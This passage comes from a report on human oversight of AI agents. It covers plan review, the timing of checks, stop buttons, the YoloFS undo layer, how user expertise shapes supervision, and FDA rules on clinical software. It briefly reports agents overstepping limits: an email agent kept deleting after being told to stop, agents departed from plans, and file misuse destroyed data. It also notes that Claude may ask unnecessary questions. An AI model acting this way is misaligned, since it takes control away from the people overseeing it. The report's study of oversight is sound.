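Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found that users can end up rubber-stamping plans, as they often do with approval requests. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is sensible if mistakes in the code do no harm before the review. But another skipped a section of a plan and later found that reading it would have saved 30 minutes.

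A plan can also look complete when it depends on something the agent doesn't know. One interviewee's agent proposed connecting two systems, but a network restriction that appeared only in another team's internal documentation made this impossible. Felder and colleagues therefore built a system, also called Waypoint, that lists the plan's assumptions and labels the evidence for each. It puts unusual decisions where the developer will see them, and ends each stage with a test or a question for the developer to settle. When 16 developers compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, they felt more in control with Waypoint, made more comments about what the software should do and how to test it, and spent longer on the review.

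An agent may not follow even a good plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs in which the agents often departed from the plans they were given. In the same analysis, a poor plan led to worse results than no plan.

Accepting a plan should therefore not count as approval for everything in it. If the office assistant writes "pay the printer's invoice" before opening the invoice, the plan can't show that the account number is new, so the bookkeeper still needs to see the payment itself.

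### When to check the work

Checking every step takes too long, but if a user checks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the result, searched the steps for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

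Zhou and colleagues' model chooses the checks that make this process as short as possible on average. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. Let *C* be the time a check takes, *D* the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, *F* the time to explain the fix, and *A* the time the agent needs to redo one step. Let *R*(*k*) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user has verified step *k*. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time from step *i* onwards is:

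*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + P(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *D* + *F* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *A* + *R*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The software starts at the last step, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the *j* that gives the lowest *T* from each point. Checking more often adds more *C* but leaves fewer steps to search and redo. The less reliable the agent is, the more often it is worth checking.

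In one study's shopping task, the agent had eight steps and an estimated 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so only about 34% of runs would have no errors. Each step took 20 seconds. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user checks after the fourth step, the agent has to redo only four, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake is in the eighth step, the earlier check wasted time.

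Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all the benefit came on tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% more.

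Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The experiment supports checking before the end, but it doesn't show that the model chooses better moments than a rule of thumb would, because the participants didn't try a simpler schedule, such as a check every four steps.

The model also assumes that people notice any error when they check. In the earlier study, the eight participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Because the model counts only time, it could let a costly payment go through without a check if the agent rarely gets payments wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

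Some participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, including shopping, but were frustrated when the agent got them wrong. How important a task feels is a poor guide to how often the agent will make mistakes. The bookkeeper could check the first three entries for the 30 invoices, because an agent that puts the tax in the wrong column will probably do so for all of them.

### Pausing, redirecting and halting

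A person can also intervene without waiting for a scheduled check. They can pause the agent to look at the work or do a step themselves before it continues, redirect it by changing its instructions partway through the task, or halt it, which ends the run.

Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent, take over its browser and hand control back. Someone booking a shuttle, for example, can choose a different seat and let the agent finish the booking. Redirecting the agent was less dependable. Ten of the twelve study participants changed the plan during a run, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

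A user should be able to stop an agent even when it doesn't follow instructions. Summer Yue told her email agent to stop, but her messages only added text to the model's input, and the deletions ended when she shut down its processes. A reliable stop button has to cut off the agent's tools and be reachable from wherever the user is. Stopping the agent doesn't undo finished steps. If the bookkeeper stops a run after three of ten payments, someone needs a record of which three went out.

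In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. But stepping in works only if the person is watching. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take over.

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Users who supervise the agent are more likely to notice a mistake, but they lose much of the benefit of delegating the work. Several Magentic-UI participants wanted to run tasks in the background while doing something else.

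An agent can also stop itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code does this more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of Anthropic's research reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. Anthropic also found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People interrupt about 5% to 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), depending on their experience.

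Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stops itself | Share | Why people interrupt it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct it or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
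| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude mostly stops because it needs a decision or more information, while people often interrupt to supply something it didn't ask for. An agent's questions therefore can't replace a person's ability to step in. The office assistant might ask which of two invoices to pay, but it would have no reason to ask about a convincing forgery. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

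The length of a run also affects whether a user can catch a problem as it happens. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem and react. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch for that long.

### Holding changes until the user has seen them

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't repair what it has already done. Of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 80 involved people who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved approval requests that didn't give the user enough information, with a little overlap between the two groups. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People are more likely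 to report serious damage, so these figures don't show how often ordinary mistakes are permanent.

Programmers often use tools such as Git to keep earlier versions of their work, but these tools track only selected files, and an agent can delete the stored history. Zhong and colleagues built an alternative, YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's files. It is named after "YOLO mode", a nickname for letting an agent run without approval.

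When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as though the change had happened, so it can continue working. At the end, the user sees a list of what the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes to the real files or discard them. The agent can't make this decision.

YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what changed. If a command meant only to tidy up code deletes the instructions, the agent can restore the files as they were before the command. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, in case going back was a mistake.

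Reading a file can't be undone, because nobody can make an agent or an attacker forget a password. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens files in protected places, such as where login keys are stored. The request names the file, and the user's answer applies however the agent tries to open it, so the agent can't get around a refusal by using another command.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. Claude Code alone failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a project's source code was copied elsewhere and then deleted from the project. The original files were safe because YoloFS hadn't applied the changes.

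On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times, down from 0.9. Codex, which relies on a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 waits and completed every task.

These counts leave out the user's final review, and no people took part in the tests. The projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a list of 300 changed files, a user could miss the same three problems that Claude missed.

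### Undo as a substitute for approval

When the user can reverse an action, the agent has less reason to ask before taking it. The user can judge the result instead of guessing what a command will do, and the agent doesn't have to wait. One review can also cover many changes. How much this helps depends on how often someone notices a mistake in time to undo it.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's edits to a price list are wrong, each wrong edit costs the company $500 if it stays, and restoring the old version costs $5. If someone notices 90% of the wrong edits in time, the average loss is $54.50 per wrong edit, or about 55 cents per edit overall. Even a perfect reviewer who checked edits beforehand would save only that 55 cents, so paying a dollar per edit for review would not be worth it. If people notice only half the wrong edits in time, the average loss rises to about $2.53 per edit. A reviewer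 who catches 90% of wrong edits beforehand would then save about $2.27 per edit, which would justify the dollar.

In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% remained unaware of it. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people can't report harm they haven't noticed. Most of the unnoticed cases involved the theft of passwords or keys, which leaves the user's files looking normal.

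Even a user who notices a problem immediately often can't take back a sent message, a payment or disclosed data. Delaying an action can sometimes help. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents use drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where possible. The office assistant could save its reply as a draft and schedule the transfer for Friday, which gives the bookkeeper time to compare the account numbers. The money will still go to the forger if nobody checks before then.

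## How the user's experience and role change the control needed

Scheduling the transfer for Friday gives the company time to catch a changed account number, but only if the person checking it knows the correct number. The bookkeeper does, but a few extra days won't help the newcomer much.

A user can be an expert in one way and a beginner in another. *Experience with the tool* comes from using an agent, and *knowledge of the subject* comes from doing the work. *Authority* is the power to decide, which the company grants. A temp who has used agents daily for a year may never have seen an invoice, while the bookkeeper may be opening the assistant for the first time. The administrator may have the authority to change all the assistant's settings but not know the printer's name.

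The control users want can also differ from the control they use or need. Researchers can learn what users want from surveys and what they do from usage logs, but to learn what users need, researchers have to count the harmful actions that users fail to stop under different control arrangements.

### The argument that experts need less control

The argument for giving experts more freedom is that they write better instructions, so the agent makes fewer mistakes. They also notice more of its mistakes and know how to fix them. Interrupting them costs more because their time is expensive.

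These claims may all be true, but they have different implications for how useful it is to ask experts for approval. Approval requests are less useful if experts' instructions lead to fewer mistakes, but more useful if experts are better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

Suppose 2% of the payments the newcomer starts are unwanted, compared with 1% of the bookkeeper's, and each unwanted payment loses $500. When asked, the newcomer catches 10% of the unwanted payments and the bookkeeper catches 90%. By the asking rule, each request saves an average of $1 when the newcomer answers it and $4.50 when the bookkeeper does. Even with the requests, the newcomer's payments lose an average of $9 each, and the bookkeeper's lose $0.50. If the bookkeeper answered the requests for the newcomer's payments, each request would save an average of $9.

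With these invented figures, the bookkeeper needs less protection than the newcomer, but the company gains more from letting the bookkeeper make decisions. Asking the newcomer for more approvals would add work and prevent little harm.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic measured how people use Claude Code as they gain experience, in a study of agent autonomy published in February 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions.

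Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption isn't proof of good supervision. Some people interrupt only because the agent is slow. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and nobody counted the mistakes in those turns.

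The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some people may have wanted more freedom from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input, which could explain some of the extra interruptions. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

Another problem is that some users leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run freely and 80 always approve its actions by hand. If 50 of the 80 get tired of clicking and stop using the product, 20 of the remaining 50 users let the agent run freely. Their share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although none of the remaining users has changed their habits.

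The most experienced users were also unusually frequent users, and few bookkeepers will ever use an office assistant as often. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day, including weekends.

Anthropic's internal records, by contrast, show that employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are per session, not per turn, so they don't contradict the others. But they suggest that how often people step in depends on the model's ability as well as their own experience.

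People sometimes supervise difficult work less closely than easy work. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Either could explain the difference without showing that complex tasks need less control.

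Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommends asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The low catch rates in experiments with approval requests support the advice against requiring approval for every action. The usage data are weaker evidence, because they don't record how much harm occurred under either method. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the product that such a rule would slow down.

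These habits may not spread to other kinds of work, because programs are unusually easy to test. Anthropic notes that users may be slower to move away from approvals where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Claude Code has since changed its default, so new users now start in auto mode, with much of the freedom that experienced users used to choose for themselves. They also have an automated reviewer, which Anthropic had not released when it collected these data. But they haven't spent months approving actions by hand and learning where the agent tends to go wrong.

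### Knowing the subject

Frequent use of a tool is no substitute for understanding the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in that particular task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the person corrected the agent or the agent corrected them.

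The rating doesn't measure programming skill. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

| How the session ended | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
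| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed without producing any code, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's own confirmation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

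Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, from users in similar occupations, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing easier work. But asking the agent to run tests makes a user look more expert, and passing tests also count as evidence of success, so some of the gap in verified success may come from experts leaving better evidence. People who know the subject still do better on partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, though Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript.

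The study also found that, on average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it, leaving most of the execution to the agent.

An expert's typical prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, and the gap appeared in every kind of work. After adjustment for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. The agent may do more because a precise instruction gives it more to work with. But taking more actions between prompts also means a mistake can spread further before the expert sees it.

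If these results hold for office work, the bookkeeper should do well with the assistant even without technical skills, because they can state which invoices to match, which differences matter and what a correct total looks like. The newcomer may be unable to tell whether the assistant's neat spreadsheet answers the question. A working knowledge of the company's suppliers would probably help the newcomer more than many more sessions with the software.

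### What practitioners allow and refuse

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners which permissions they would give an agent. Of the 115 people in the survey, 107 answered these questions:

| Attitude | Kind of request or access | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Reading only | 98.1% |
| | Work in an isolated or controlled environment | 82.2% |
| | Access with clear limits | 81.3% |
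| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Anything that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights on the computer | 56.1% |
| | Deleting files | 23.4% |

Nearly everyone was more comfortable with reading, but most still ruled out access to sensitive data. Someone who really never allows access to email couldn't use the office assistant. Respondents may have been thinking of coding agents, which seldom need a mailbox, and some would probably relax the limit for a tool they found useful.

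How closely people supervise an agent depends on the situation. About 70% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and about 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Once the agent had performed reliably, 32% trusted it enough to supervise it less.

Deadlines can override all of this. One senior practitioner, with six to ten years in the industry but less than six months' experience with AI assistants, described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". They generated the code, tested it later and shipped it. Another senior interviewee sometimes just hoped the agent would do the right thing, while a junior one stepped in whenever an agent reported making a change but didn't show it.

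The interviews show that a senior title doesn't guarantee close supervision. Three people are too few to establish that juniors are more careful, and Salerno and colleagues couldn't compare the groups in their survey because they didn't record seniority. A company that gives senior staff fewer safeguards is relying on them to check the system's work, though they may have the least time to do it.

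Experience with an agent can also make people either more or less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. A designer couldn't tell these two people apart by counting the sessions they had completed.

Users' confidence is also a poor guide to how much control they need. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. In the interviews, where people could explain themselves at more length, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. A product that removed safeguards for users who declared themselves experts would rely on a judgment that people make badly.

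Among respondents, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 56% wanted finer control over its permissions. But 42% already skipped some of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information, and 40% let agents run with little active monitoring. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend making important actions easier to find rather than simply showing more information. A complete record is still useful after something has gone wrong, even if nobody usually reads it.

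People outside the software industry may be no more cautious than those in it. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, approved much of the overreach they were asked about, but the experiment had no comparison group of software professionals.

These results may not carry over to clinicians, older people or blind people, who may need a different form of control as well as a different amount. For example, if an approval request marks changes only in red and green, a blind bookkeeper can't answer it, even if they know which payments are right. The software also needs to describe the changes in words.

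### A law that depends on the user

US law on medical software takes into account whether users can check the software's recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the law. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued earlier that month.

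Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exclusion. It can't analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. Its purpose must be to support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

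One of the FDA's examples is a program that identifies which type of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to suit a patient best and lists the available products. The program is not a medical device if it is for health professionals and lets them review its reasoning, but it is a medical device if it gives the same recommendation directly to patients. The stakes are the same in both cases and neither version takes any action, so the legal difference comes entirely from the intended user.

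Even qualified professionals need supporting information to judge the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that the software explain in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, describe the data and studies behind them, and point out missing information about the patient. The FDA also recommends putting the most relevant facts first, to avoid overwhelming the reader.

Professionals also need time to check the software's output. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can escape device regulation in practice. If it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours instead, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example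 of an alarm for stroke or sepsis. The alarm software is a device even if the doctor who receives the alarm is a leading specialist.

The law uses profession as a rough substitute for ability. The FDA's definition of a health professional includes anyone with a license, registration or certificate to provide care, including physicians, dentists and social workers. Someone who has managed their own diabetes for 30 years may understand a recommendation about insulin better than a newly qualified dentist. But a regulator can't test every user, and a license is easy to check.

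The exclusion also depends mainly on whether professionals *can* review a recommendation, not on how often they do. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test with users whether they can. A doctor with all the necessary information can still accept a bad recommendation without reading it, as many people do with approval requests.

Software classified as a device isn't always strictly regulated, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. The 2026 guidance also leaves patient software to existing policies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the omission of consumer tools among its main points.

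In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper suggests rating risk on two scales, one from software that only informs to software that acts autonomously, and the other from limited to severe consequences. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that software for patients may need stronger controls because people with limited expertise find it harder to recognize errors.

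The paper therefore combines all three parts of the claim that control should depend on the stakes, whether the system acts, and who uses it, but nobody has tried this approach in practice. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as a basis for discussion that proposes no policy change. Comments closed on October 19, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

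Patients are less able to check the software they use, so regulation strengthens control by putting more responsibility on the manufacturer and the FDA, not by giving patients more settings or more requests to answer. A company can likewise have someone else make the decisions that a newcomer isn't ready for.

### Individual users and administrators

Limits that an administrator sets for a whole organization protect newcomers even if they don't know what could go wrong. These limits also protect people who never use the assistant, such as employees whose salaries are in the payroll file.

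Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues trusted agents more because they worked in a controlled environment or their employer provided safeguards. Three also paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. Relying on safeguards is reasonable for the actions they cover, but users may not know exactly which actions those are. For example, if a company caps payments at $5,000, employees may assume the system is safe and approve a forged invoice for $900. Administrators should therefore tell users what the safeguards don't catch.

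Administrators can also make bad rules because they don't do the work themselves. A ban on payments to new accounts would stop the forgery, but it would also stop the company from paying the printer if the printer really did change banks. The bookkeeper needs to be able to see which rule blocked the payment and request an exception.

Users who know more shouldn't automatically get more authority. The bookkeeper may understand the company's payments better than anyone, but should not be able to raise their own payment limit, because a dishonest bookkeeper, or anyone who stole the bookkeeper's login, could then raise it to steal from the company. The administrator can set the limit but may not be the right person to decide whether an invoice is genuine.

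### Dividing control over the invoice

The company could divide control over the office assistant like this:

| Decision | Newcomer | Bookkeeper | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a reply | Edits a draft, with suggested options | Writes instructions or uses a saved template | Sets rules for confidential information |
| Usual invoice, usual account | Prepares the payment | Approves it or sets a standing rule | Sets the maximum amount |
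| Invoice with a new account number | Sees why the payment is on hold | Phones the printer on a known number, then decides | Makes the check compulsory |
| Very large payment | Prepares it | Checks it first | Names a second person who must approve it |
| Opening the payroll file | Has no access | Has access only if the job requires it | Grants and removes access |
| Stopping the assistant | Can stop their own tasks | Can stop any payment task | Can stop everything |

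The newcomer has little power to approve payments but plenty of control over drafts, where mistakes do little harm and practice is useful. They can also stop the assistant if something looks wrong. An unnecessary stop may delay a bill, but the newcomer doesn't need to be certain of a problem before asking someone to look.

The bookkeeper gets fewer requests than someone who approves every action, but answering them takes the bookkeeper's knowledge. Even an expert in a hurry may approve a request without reading it, so the bank should hold a payment to a new account until the bookkeeper records the phone call.

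The administrator controls the limits and the login's permissions and should record every change to them, but doesn't need to approve the bookkeeper's ordinary payments. In a company too small to have an administrator, the owner could set the limits and have the bank require the owner's approval for any change.

These roles should change as the newcomer learns. The number of sessions they have completed and a long history of clicking "allow" are both poor reasons to give them more authority. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

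The company could instead mix ten test invoices with wrong account numbers into the genuine ones and see how many the newcomer catches. Someone who catches 70% of wrong account numbers on average would catch all ten less than 3% of the time, so a perfect result would be good evidence that the newcomer does better than that. The tests must not be able to send real money, and the newcomer shouldn't know which week they will arrive. If the newcomer passes, the administrator could let them approve usual invoices up to $500 and keep sending new account numbers to the bookkeeper.
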